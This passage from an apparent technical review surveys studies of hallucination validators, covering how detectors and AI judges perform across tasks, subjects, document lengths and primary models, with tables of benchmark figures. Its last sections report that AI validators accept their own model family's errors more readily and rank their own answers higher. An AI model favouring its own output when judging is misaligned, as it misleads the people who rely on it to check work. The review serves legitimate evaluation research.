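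The labels are another limitation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, labelled each answer as a hallucination or not by comparing it with reference answers. It did this even for code, where running the program would have been more reliable. Still, the benchmark gives good reason to expect that detectors will rank differently on different tasks.

### Four collections of summaries

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested validators that do read the source. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which makes one of the validators, HHEM. They compared trained detectors and prompted general models on four sets of summaries with human labels. The task was therefore the same throughout, but the source texts and primary models differed:

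- AggreFact has summaries written by older models, from before ChatGPT.
- The RAGTruth part has news summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.
- TofuEval has summaries of meetings.
- FaithBench has summaries by ten newer models, of articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for validators that read each summary whole.

| Validator | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
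|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large, trained | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| TrueTeacher, trained | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, trained | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, trained | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

All six validators score within 10 points of each other on AggreFact, but the best and worst are 32 points apart on RAGTruth. Someone who tested only on AggreFact might choose TrueTeacher over GPT-4o to save money. They would lose little accuracy on AggreFact, but about 24 points on each of the next two sets.

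Training on similar data did not guarantee a high score. HHEM was trained partly on examples from RAGTruth but still scored only 64.4 per cent on it. The 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck was the only trained detector in the table that performed about equally well on the first three sets.

Scores on FaithBench are low partly because its articles were selected using disagreements among detectors. Those detectors included TrueTeacher, HHEM and GPT-4o, so these three in particular may do worse there than on ordinary articles. But o3-mini and Bespoke-MiniCheck were not used in the selection, and their scores also fell sharply.

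The best way to use a validator also differed between test sets. When HHEM checked FaithBench summaries claim by claim, its balanced accuracy rose from 52.6 to 66.7 per cent, but on AggreFact the same change lowered it from 76.6 to 73.2. With a different prompt, o3-mini improved from 63.3 to 68.8 per cent on FaithBench but fell from 75.6 to 69.2 on TofuEval. A company that moves a validator to a new task may therefore have to reconsider which prompt to use and whether to check claim by claim.

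### What do local examples add?

Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, a method that shows a language model judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the judge sees nine annotated summaries and assesses the tenth.

With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0 per cent. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81 per cent) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87 per cent). These figures leave out the doubtful cases, including 84 summaries with statements that are true but missing from the article. FaithJudge flagged 34 of those 84.

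The researchers also tried the method on other tasks. The table shows o3-mini's balanced accuracy in per cent with and without annotated examples. The FaithBench figures are lower here because they include the doubtful summaries and count them as hallucinated.

| Task | Prompt only | With annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions (RAGTruth) | 75.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering (RAGTruth) | 81.6 | 85.4 |
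| News summaries (RAGTruth) | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| News summaries (FaithBench) | 65.2 | 77.6 |

The examples helped on every task, and on RAGTruth they almost eliminated the differences between tasks. But the judge needs human annotations of other answers based on the same source, so this result shows that local labels help, not that the judge can work without them. A shop could provide such annotations because thousands of customers ask about the same refund policy, but a hospital could not do so for a new patient's record that nobody has summarised before.

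### Do prompted models cope better than trained ones?

In the summary comparison, the prompted general models had higher average scores than the trained detectors, and GPT-4o's scores on the first three sets were within five points of each other. A general model is less exposed to shortcuts like the one in RAGTruth, and its training data covers far more subjects than a detector's training set could.

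Prompted models' scores still vary from one task to another. Si and colleagues tested them on 12 datasets, including summaries, long answers to questions and claims that need several pieces of evidence. GPT-4o scored between 62.3 and 86.9, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on scored between 76.8 and 92.1. The two models had their lowest scores on different collections of news summaries. GPT-4o scored 62.3 on AggreFact-CNN and 74.9 on AggreFact-XSum, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.8 on the first and 76.8 on the second.

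Training on varied data may make a small detector less dependent on one task. FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter detector that Si and colleagues built, had a better overall result on the 12 datasets than GPT-5.2 and o3. They filtered its training data in three ways:

1. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 label each claim and explain its verdict, and discarded examples where its label disagreed with the original one.
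2. They kept an explanation only if it made the correct label more likely in the eyes of the model they were about to train.
3. They grouped similar pairs of documents and claims and took the most central pair from each of K groups. An example stayed in the training data only if showing it to the model made the correct label more likely for at least K/2 of these central pairs.

The last filter removes examples that help with only one kind of text. The result suggests that the breadth of the training data matters more than whether a validator is trained or prompted, but it does not show how FaithLens would perform on a task unlike any of the 12.

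### From mathematics to code

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called TokenHD on a task that its training data did not include. TokenHD gives every token in an answer a risk score, so it can mark where a solution goes wrong. It evaluates the reasoning without a source document to check it against.

To train it, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve mathematics problems and had four other models mark the errors in the solutions. They combined the four sets of marks, weighting each model so that the result best matched a small set of more reliable labels. They then trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the combined marks.

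GPT-5 and another strong model supplied the labels for the tests. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version on answers by GPT-4o-mini. F1 measures how well this version marked the wrong tokens in faulty answers. The last column gives the share of tokens it correctly left unmarked in sound answers.

| Test | Training data | F1 on faulty answers | Tokens passed in sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|
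| Math-500 | Mathematics | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| Code-Elo | Mathematics | 49.4 | 99.0% |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | Mathematics | 41.3 | 98.7% |
| Math-500 | Mathematics and code | 64.6 | 98.6% |
| Code-Elo | Mathematics and code | 73.6 | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | Mathematics and code | 70.2 | 93.6% |

The mathematics detector lost about a quarter of its F1 on Code-Elo and more than a third on LiveCodeBench-Lite. Its false alarms did not increase, so it probably failed mainly by missing errors. Adding code to the training data restored its F1 without harming its results on mathematics. However, the share of tokens it flagged in correct code rose from roughly 1 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more code overall.

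Min and colleagues also tried to fix this with fewer resources by training separate detectors and merging their weights. Simple averaging gave an F1 of 68.0 on Code-Elo but lowered the Math-500 score to 48.8.

Changing the subject seems to have hurt performance less than changing the task. The researchers tested the mathematics detector on science questions, physics problems and questions about financial reports, all of which still required step-by-step reasoning. It did better than GPT-4.1 and the untrained Qwen3 model on all three sets. This may be because a wrong calculation in physics or finance looks much like one in mathematics, while a fault in a program looks quite different.

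#### The same detector with other primary models

The detector also performed well on mathematics answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but not on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Math-500, its F1 was 64.6 for GPT-4o-mini's answers and 41.4 for Gemini's. On Gemini's code, its F1 was only 22.4 for Code-Elo and 27.6 for LiveCodeBench-Lite.

Adding Gemini's answers and code to the training data raised the two code scores to 68.2 and 56.8, but the mathematics score only to 42.5. The extra data removed most of the gap between tasks, but not the gap between primary models on mathematics. Gemini's mathematical errors may be harder to find, or the labelling models may have marked them less consistently.

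### From general knowledge to biomedical claims

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report a much worse failure. They trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small classifier, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a dataset whose wrong answers ChatGPT was asked to write. On 4,500 other HaluEval examples, it reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977. They then tested it without further training on 106 claims from SciFact, a dataset that pairs biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts.

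The detector's AUROC fell to 0.515, its F1 to 0.517 and its accuracy to 0.349. A program that flagged every claim would get the same F1 and accuracy if 37 of the 106 claims were false. The paper confirms that the detector labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinations. With an AUROC so close to 0.5, a different threshold would not have helped.

The opposite happened with TokenHD on code, where the detector seems to have missed errors. A company therefore can't assume that a validator will err in a particular direction, too strict or too lenient, on an unfamiliar task or subject, so it has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

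Chundru and Biswas blame the technical vocabulary and cautious wording of scientific claims. Those come with the change of subject, but the test also changed the task and who wrote the text. SciFact's claims don't answer questions, and people wrote them, whereas a language model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers. We can't tell from the result how much each change contributed.

#### Did the detector use the evidence?

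The researchers also removed the supporting text from the HaluEval examples and ran the same detector again. If the detector had been comparing answers with that text, its performance should have dropped sharply.

| HaluEval task | F1 with evidence | F1 without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Chundru and Biswas take the overall drop from 0.91 to 0.82 as a sign that the detector reasons from the evidence. That is a fair reading for summaries, but for question answering the detector hardly needed the evidence. They suggest that it responded to implausible names and numbers, but it may also have responded to ChatGPT's way of writing wrong answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's finding that word overlap alone nearly solves HaluEval makes the second explanation more likely.

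A detector that works this way would be little use at the refund desk, where "45 days" is just as plausible as "30 days" until someone checks the policy. A company can easily test any validator by removing the evidence and scoring it again. If the score barely changes, the validator is relying on some other cue, which may be absent from the next task.

#### Which repair worked?

Chundru and Biswas then used 484 SciFact examples to train three detectors for the biomedical claims.

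| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HaluEval only | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, was the only model to do clearly better than simple rules. A program that passed every claim would have an accuracy of 0.651, which is higher than the accuracy of either version of DeBERTa trained on SciFact.

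The small number of examples probably limited DeBERTa's performance. In a separate test on HaluEval, it learned almost nothing from 2,100 examples and needed about 5,000 to reach an F1 of 0.70. Few companies have 5,000 labelled errors in a specialised subject, so most may do better to start with a model already trained on the subject than with a detector that has excellent results elsewhere. The study did not test the obvious alternative, a large prompted model.

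### Medicine, finance and law are not single tasks

Even within medicine, a detector may not carry over from one dataset to another. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested detectors that read the activations of BioMistral-7B, a medical language model. One detector scored 0.954 on the dataset it was trained on, an automatically generated set of questions about medical research abstracts. It scored 0.737 on similar questions with human labels. The largest drops came when the type of question changed, with scores of 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of medical exam questions. These detectors don't use a second model to check answers, so the size of the drop may not apply to a validator agent.

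Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, did test second-model validators on several medical tasks. Their method, MedVAL, trains a validator without labels from doctors. One model produces a clean text and a version with a chosen level of error, δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (dangerous). Another model then estimates the level of error in both. If its estimates are a for the clean text and b for the altered one, the pair gets a consistency score:

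M = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

If δ is 0.67 and the estimates are 0 and 0.67, M is 1. If the second model gives both texts the same estimate, 0.33, M is 0.89. The researchers trained validators only on pairs whose score exceeded a threshold.

Twelve doctors labelled 840 outputs from six tasks for the test. Three of the tasks had been used to train the validators: answering questions about medication, shortening patients' questions and summarising radiology reports. The other three were not used in training: simplifying the conclusions of radiology reports for patients, translating hospital notes into Spanish and summarising conversations between doctors and patients. The simplification task was similar to one used in training, though, which was simplifying the findings section of radiology reports.

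Across ten models, training raised the average F1 for classifying outputs as safe or unsafe from 66.2 to 82.8 per cent. This is encouraging for changes of task within one subject, but the average combines familiar and new tasks, so the gain on the new ones could be smaller. All six tasks were medical, so the results do not show whether the method works on another subject.

The mathematics detector's result on questions about company reports is a good sign for finance, but it concerns calculation. It does not show whether the detector would detect a summary that attributed a profit warning to the wrong company.

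None of these studies tested a validator on legal text. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* describes LegalBench, a benchmark with 162 tasks covering six types of legal reasoning. That range suggests a single "legal" score could mask differences in performance between tasks. A law firm that wants to check contract summaries would have to test its validator on contract summaries, even if the validator had already done well on questions about court decisions.

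## Do results hold when prompts and documents get longer?

A 200-page contract comes to roughly 100,000 tokens, far more than most tests of validators have used. The requests in the Ngo-Ho study averaged about 8,000 tokens, and the call-centre study worked with blocks of 150 words. Studies also use "long" for four different things:

| What gets longer | At the refund desk | What changes for the validator |
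|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Its own prompt gains 30 rules about exceptions | More rules to apply to every reply |
| Evidence | A 200-page supplier contract replaces the one-page policy | More text to search for the relevant passage |
| Answer | A three-page report replaces a two-line reply | More claims to check |
| Conversation so far | The customer has already sent 40 messages | More earlier statements to keep track of |

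Most of the research tests length by giving the validator longer evidence to check answers against. A validator that finds the right clause in a long contract may still do badly when checking a long report about a short policy, so results for one kind of length may not hold for others.

A validator can fail in several ways when the evidence is long. The system may cut the text off at the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The model may overlook a relevant passage or fail to connect facts from different sections. It may also stop following its instructions and return something other than a verdict.

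### Does length itself do the damage?

To isolate the effect of length, a test has to keep the claim and evidence the same and change only the amount of filler. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, using claims from three datasets and five open models. They placed the evidence at 11 points in a text about llamas and varied the total length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

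Accuracy generally fell as the text grew, but the drop depended heavily on where the evidence appeared. On the FEVEROUS dataset, Llama-3.1-70B judged 82 per cent of claims correctly when it saw only the claim and the evidence. When the evidence came at the start of a longer text, it scored 83 or 84 per cent at every length. When the evidence came 70 per cent of the way through, its score fell from 83 per cent at 2,048 tokens to 64 per cent at 8,192. It scored 62 per cent with no evidence, so the evidence barely helped at that length.

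The decline was not steady for every model. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192. The larger one, Qwen3-32B, was the most stable of the five models.

Unrelated filler is easy to tell apart from the evidence, but a contract contains many similar clauses. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared the two situations using small open models. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 per cent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was replaced with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 tokens or more.

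Liu's explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. If s is the model's relevance score for the evidence and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of everything else, the evidence gets this share of the attention:

a = eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

If the evidence has an attention score of 5, a thousand irrelevant tokens scoring −5 each would still leave it with 96 per cent of the attention, but one near-copy that also scores 5 would cut its share to about half. In Liu's measurements, the attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the models' losses, while length explained 2 to 8 per cent. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

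The experiment also exaggerates the problem. When two sentences give different codes for the same river, nothing in the text shows which is right, so part of the fall comes from questions that can't be answered. Real documents can contain similar conflicts, though, such as a contract with both an original clause and a later amendment, and the validator then needs a rule for choosing between them.

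*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. When the researchers used blank spaces as filler, Llama-3-8B lost up to 20 per cent of its performance at 30,000 tokens and Mistral-7B up to 17 per cent. They also found a loss when they hid the filler from the model but kept the gap it left. Liu reproduced that loss on exam questions, but in the code-finding task, hidden filler lowered the score by 46 points while the same filler left visible didn't lower it at all. The gap itself may therefore cause the loss. However, blank spaces also lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's exam score in Liu's test, from 59 to 36 per cent at 4,096 tokens. Length alone can evidently hurt some models on tasks that need reasoning, but a company can't predict the size of the effect from the token count.

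### When the document does not fit

Small classifiers that check answers often accept only about 8,000 tokens, and a system that uses one on a longer document usually drops the text beyond that limit. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector that accepts 32,000 tokens and compared it with one that accepts 8,000. They tested both on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote the answers, and the researchers inserted errors into half of them.

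| | 32,000-token detector | 8,000-token detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with text cut off | 0% | 95% |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A strict validator should mark a claim "not found" when the relevant clause is missing from its input. The shorter-context detector instead missed nearly all the errors, so its users would have had little warning that it wasn't receiving most of the evidence.

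This comparison mainly tests the effect of truncation. It does not show how one detector's performance changes as documents get longer, and some of the difference in scores may come from the detectors themselves. On RAGTruth, where no document exceeds 2,632 tokens, the detector with the shorter input limit was better at marking the hallucinated words, with an F1 of 0.62 against 0.53 for the other.

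The longer detector's scores are also modest, implying a precision of about 46 per cent. The paper does not specify whether the scores were calculated per word or per answer. If they were calculated per answer, a program that flagged every answer would have had a higher F1 (0.67).

A model may not be able to use all of a document that fits in its context window. In a separate test, the network behind the detector with the longer window had to fill in a hidden word that had appeared earlier in the text. It did this reliably when the earlier mention was up to about 2,000 tokens away, but not at 4,000 or more.

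Truncation can also affect a benchmark score without being obvious from it. The detector in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) read at most 1,800 tokens of source text and 256 of the answer. These limits truncated 23.4 per cent of the cases in one collection, RAGBench, and left 72 marked hallucinations outside the text the detector scored.

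Some services reject long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how well models pick the better of two responses to long texts. Two models with 32,000-token limits scored about 45 per cent overall, because the services rejected most of the longest cases. The models were right on 70 and 74 per cent of the cases they answered.

### How splitting the text adds errors

A validator can handle a long document or answer by splitting it into chunks, but false alarms then add up, as they do in claim-by-claim checking. If it makes n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of f, and flags an answer when any check fails, the share of sound answers it flags is:

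1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a validator runs 20 independent checks on a sound answer, each with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the chance that at least one check flags the answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. To flag no more than 5 per cent of sound answers, the validator would need a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.26 per cent per check.

Splitting the evidence into passages can make a validator accept more unsupported claims. Suppose it compares an unsupported claim with 20 passages and accepts the claim if any one of them seems to support it. If each comparison has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding support, and the errors are independent, the validator will accept the claim about 33 per cent of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, and the rate will be lower if the same misreading affects many checks. A company therefore has to test the whole pipeline as well as the single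 check.

Splitting a document into chunks can also separate facts that belong together. A summary might state that a supplier can end a contract after two late payments. If one section defines "late", another gives the right to end the contract and an amendment sets the number at two, no single passage supports the claim.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic measures of faithfulness on summaries of long documents. For each sentence of a summary, their system found the most similar source sentences, scored the summary sentence against each one and kept the highest score. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of the source sentence raised MiniCheck's average score for summaries of legal judgments from 0.47 to 0.60, and AlignScore's from 0.36 to 0.64. Both measures gave lower scores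 to general statements that resembled many parts of a judgment than to specific statements.

Those results are consistent with difficulty checking claims when the evidence is scattered, but Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for the summaries. A wider window may also have raised the scores of incorrect sentences, and some of the general statements may really have been less accurate.

Another approach is to combine the chunks before reaching a verdict. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, tested this on chapters from BookSum, a collection of books with human-written summaries. It works as follows:

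1. The system divides the chapter into up to 32 chunks and the summary into up to 8, each of 256 tokens.
2. RoBERTa, a small language model, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. An attention layer compares all the chunks and learns which ones matter most.
4. The system combines the results into one representation and classifies the whole summary once.

This method avoids adding up separate verdicts, but the evidence that it works is weak. GPT-4o inserted an error into 52 per cent of the 950 test summaries, and the detector's precision was only 54.5 per cent and its recall 73.2 per cent. Those figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 54 per cent, but the paper reports 67.2 per cent. The chapters averaged 5,101 tokens, and the researchers did not compare different lengths, so the study can't show whether the method works as well on longer documents.

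A validator could also check many claims in a single call. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studied prompts with many separate items, which models handle less well as the number of items grows. When the researchers kept the number of items fixed and added irrelevant text, raising the average item from about 136 to 326 tokens, success rates stayed about the same. This suggests that the number of claims in a call may affect a validator's performance more than the length of each claim.

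### Novels from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark published in August, is the most direct comparison of hallucination detection at different lengths. Models read part of a Chinese or English novel and judge whether a summary of it contains a hallucination. The test set has 200 summaries at 16,000 tokens, 200 at 32,000, 100 at 64,000 and 100 at 100,000. Language models made some of the errors while summarising, and the researchers had other models insert the rest.

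Half the summaries at each length contain a hallucination, so guessing would score 50. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
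| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored zero because it stopped returning verdicts and instead repeated itself or wrote a new summary. The researchers counted every such output as wrong. A company could detect this failure with a simple format check. Qwen3-14B's fall almost to the level of guessing is harder to notice, because its wrong verdicts look as plausible as its right ones.

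Most of the models did worse on the longest texts than on the shortest, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not. With only 100 cases at each of the two longest lengths, small differences in score are weak evidence of a real change. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens runs from 65 to 82 per cent, which includes its score at every other length.

The models also failed in different ways, which balanced accuracy does not show. The next table gives the percentage of hallucinated summaries that each model flagged and the percentage of sound summaries that it passed.

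| Model | Flagged, 16,000 | Flagged, 100,000 | Passed, 16,000 | Passed, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 33 | 98 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | 36 | 93 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 82 | 84 | 84 |

On the longest texts, DeepSeek-V3 missed more hallucinations, while Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected more summaries. A company that moves to longer documents therefore can't compensate by making every validator stricter.

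*LongNovel* varies more than the length of the text. The passages differ between settings, and the target length of the summaries grows from 900 words at the shortest setting to 1,500 at the longest, so the models had more claims to check as well as more text to read. Results also varied widely by type of error. GPT-5.2 identified 83 per cent of the wrong numbers but only 36 per cent of the errors in the order of events, which often can't be found without comparing distant parts of the story.

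#### Where reasoning and retrieval helped

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent at 100,000 tokens, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 67 to 61. It made little difference for GPT-5.2. The test sets were too small to justify preferring one prompt, but the results are a reason to try both.

Retrieval had a much larger effect on one model. The researchers split the summary into pieces of about 75 characters and matched each to a section of the novel. If a piece failed, the model rechecked it against the whole text, and the summary passed only if every piece did.

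| | 64,000, whole text | 64,000, retrieval | 100,000, whole text | 100,000, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68 | 51 | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 83 | 74 | 75 |

With retrieval, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 84 per cent of the sound summaries at 64,000 tokens and 92 per cent at 100,000. Such high rates would be expected from repeated checks by a model that often makes mistakes on single pieces. If a summary had 20 pieces, an independent false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent on each would be enough to reject 84 per cent of sound summaries. DeepSeek-V3 did better with larger pieces, which meant fewer checks, while GPT-5.2 did best with pieces of 75 to 100 characters.

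Scores also changed when the summary came before the novel instead of after it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67 to 48 per cent at 100,000 tokens, while Qwen3-8B rose from 48 to 59 per cent.

Training helped more consistently. After fine-tuning on passages of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 76 per cent at 100,000 tokens, up from 48 per cent. Its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so the gain may be smaller on contracts. *SynClaimEval* (2025) also found that training on longer source texts, up to 16,000 tokens, gave better results than training on shorter ones, though its Qwen model still scored lower than it had before any training.

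### When the answer is long

There is less evidence about long answers. In most earlier tests of model judges, the outputs averaged between about 100 and 450 tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses outputs that average about 9,250 tokens, including research reports and surveys. The judges' accuracy varied widely between tasks, but most of the tasks concern quality or preference. The researchers also stress that long outputs require different kinds of judgment as well as more reading.

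In the part of the test closest to a validator's work, models judge whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning is correct. GPT-5.2 was right 71 per cent of the time without reference material and 82 per cent with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 60 per cent of the time without it and 89 per cent with it. These outputs averaged only about 3,050 tokens, and the test did not compare short and long versions of the same answer.

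Tests that compare answer lengths often change something else too. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens came from different prompts than those with a limit of 256, and had a different mix of labels. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted existing outputs by length and found that an external judge's AUROC did not decline steadily as outputs got longer. It ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across four groups, and was 0.80 on the longest tenth. That tenth contained only 31 cases, and the cutoff for it was just 292 characters.

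### More documents can mean more errors to catch

Long evidence may also cause the primary model to make more errors. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested up to 35 open models in runs that used 172 billion tokens in total. Some questions were about people or details that did not exist in the documents, and Roig counted how often each model made up an answer. The table gives each model's lowest rate across four randomness settings, in per cent.

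| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |

In Roig's test, most models fabricated more as the context grew, though a few, such as Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Comparisons between lengths only make sense within a single model, because 35 models were tested at the shortest length and 11 at the longest. The number of documents also grew with the context, so the test does not isolate the effect of length.

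These rates apply only to questions with no answer in the documents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the documents and that all answers to the other 900 are sound. GLM-4.6 would fabricate about 7 answers at 32,000 tokens and 70 at 200,000. A validator that caught 80 per cent of fabrications and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of sound answers at both lengths would miss one or two fabrications at 32,000 tokens and 14 at 200,000. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are fabricated, would still rise from about 5 to 38 per cent. A company that tracked only precision would therefore see an improvement, even though ten times as many fabricated answers reached its customers.

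## Does a result hold when the primary model changes?

Suppose the online shop replaces the language model behind its refund assistant but keeps the same validator, policy and customers. The validator's task stays the same, but it now checks answers from a model it hasn't been tested on. This is a distribution shift, because the new model's errors may be rarer, subtler or different in kind.

A validator's precision falls when the primary model makes fewer errors, even if the validator works exactly as before. If the assistant's error rate fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the precision of the refund desk's validator would fall from 67 to about 30 per cent.

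Subtler errors do more damage because validators miss more of them. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then each judge answers from all 15 without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the validators showed the same trend. When they answered wrongly, strong models tended to reason consistently from an early mistake, whereas weak models often contradicted themselves.

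At those rates, a better primary model could let more errors through. If the old model was wrong 20 per cent of the time and the new one 10 per cent, the share of all answers that were wrong and undetected would rise:

- Old model: 20% × 32% missed = 6.4%
- New model: 10% × 83% missed = 8.3%

Models can also make different kinds of errors. In an example from *The Detectability Gap* (2026), LLaDA gave the same wrong answer, *Bleak House*, in all three attempts at a question about Dickens, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. A check that looks for disagreement between repeated answers could catch Dream's error but not LLaDA's. Some trained detectors still work when the model changes. Min and colleagues trained one on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers, and it also worked well on those from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, though less well on Gemini's. Lin and colleagues' detector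 did almost as well when other models inserted the errors.

### Why choose a validator from another family?

A model family is a group of models from one developer that usually share much of their design and training data. The main reason to choose a validator from another family is that models tend to accept their own mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each validator was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six accepted their own errors more readily, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. A validator that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70 and 90 per cent of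 its own.

When the same model was asked the question again with its wrong answer hidden, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79 per cent of cases.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. They measured how similar pairs of models' written solutions were, and validators accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This held both within and across model families, so the similarity of two models' answers may predict these errors better than whether the models belong to the same family.

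### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model may also prefer its own writing when nothing is clearly wrong with the alternatives. Measuring this requires separating favouritism from quality, since a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this by comparing several judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

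self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own model

A model's self-preference is +2 if it ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank that answer fourth on average. The average self-preference was +1.22 places, out of a possible seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, from +0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09, so hiding the names does little to prevent self-preference.

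*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four older open families compared pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own answers. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Familiar wording may partly explain this. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent.

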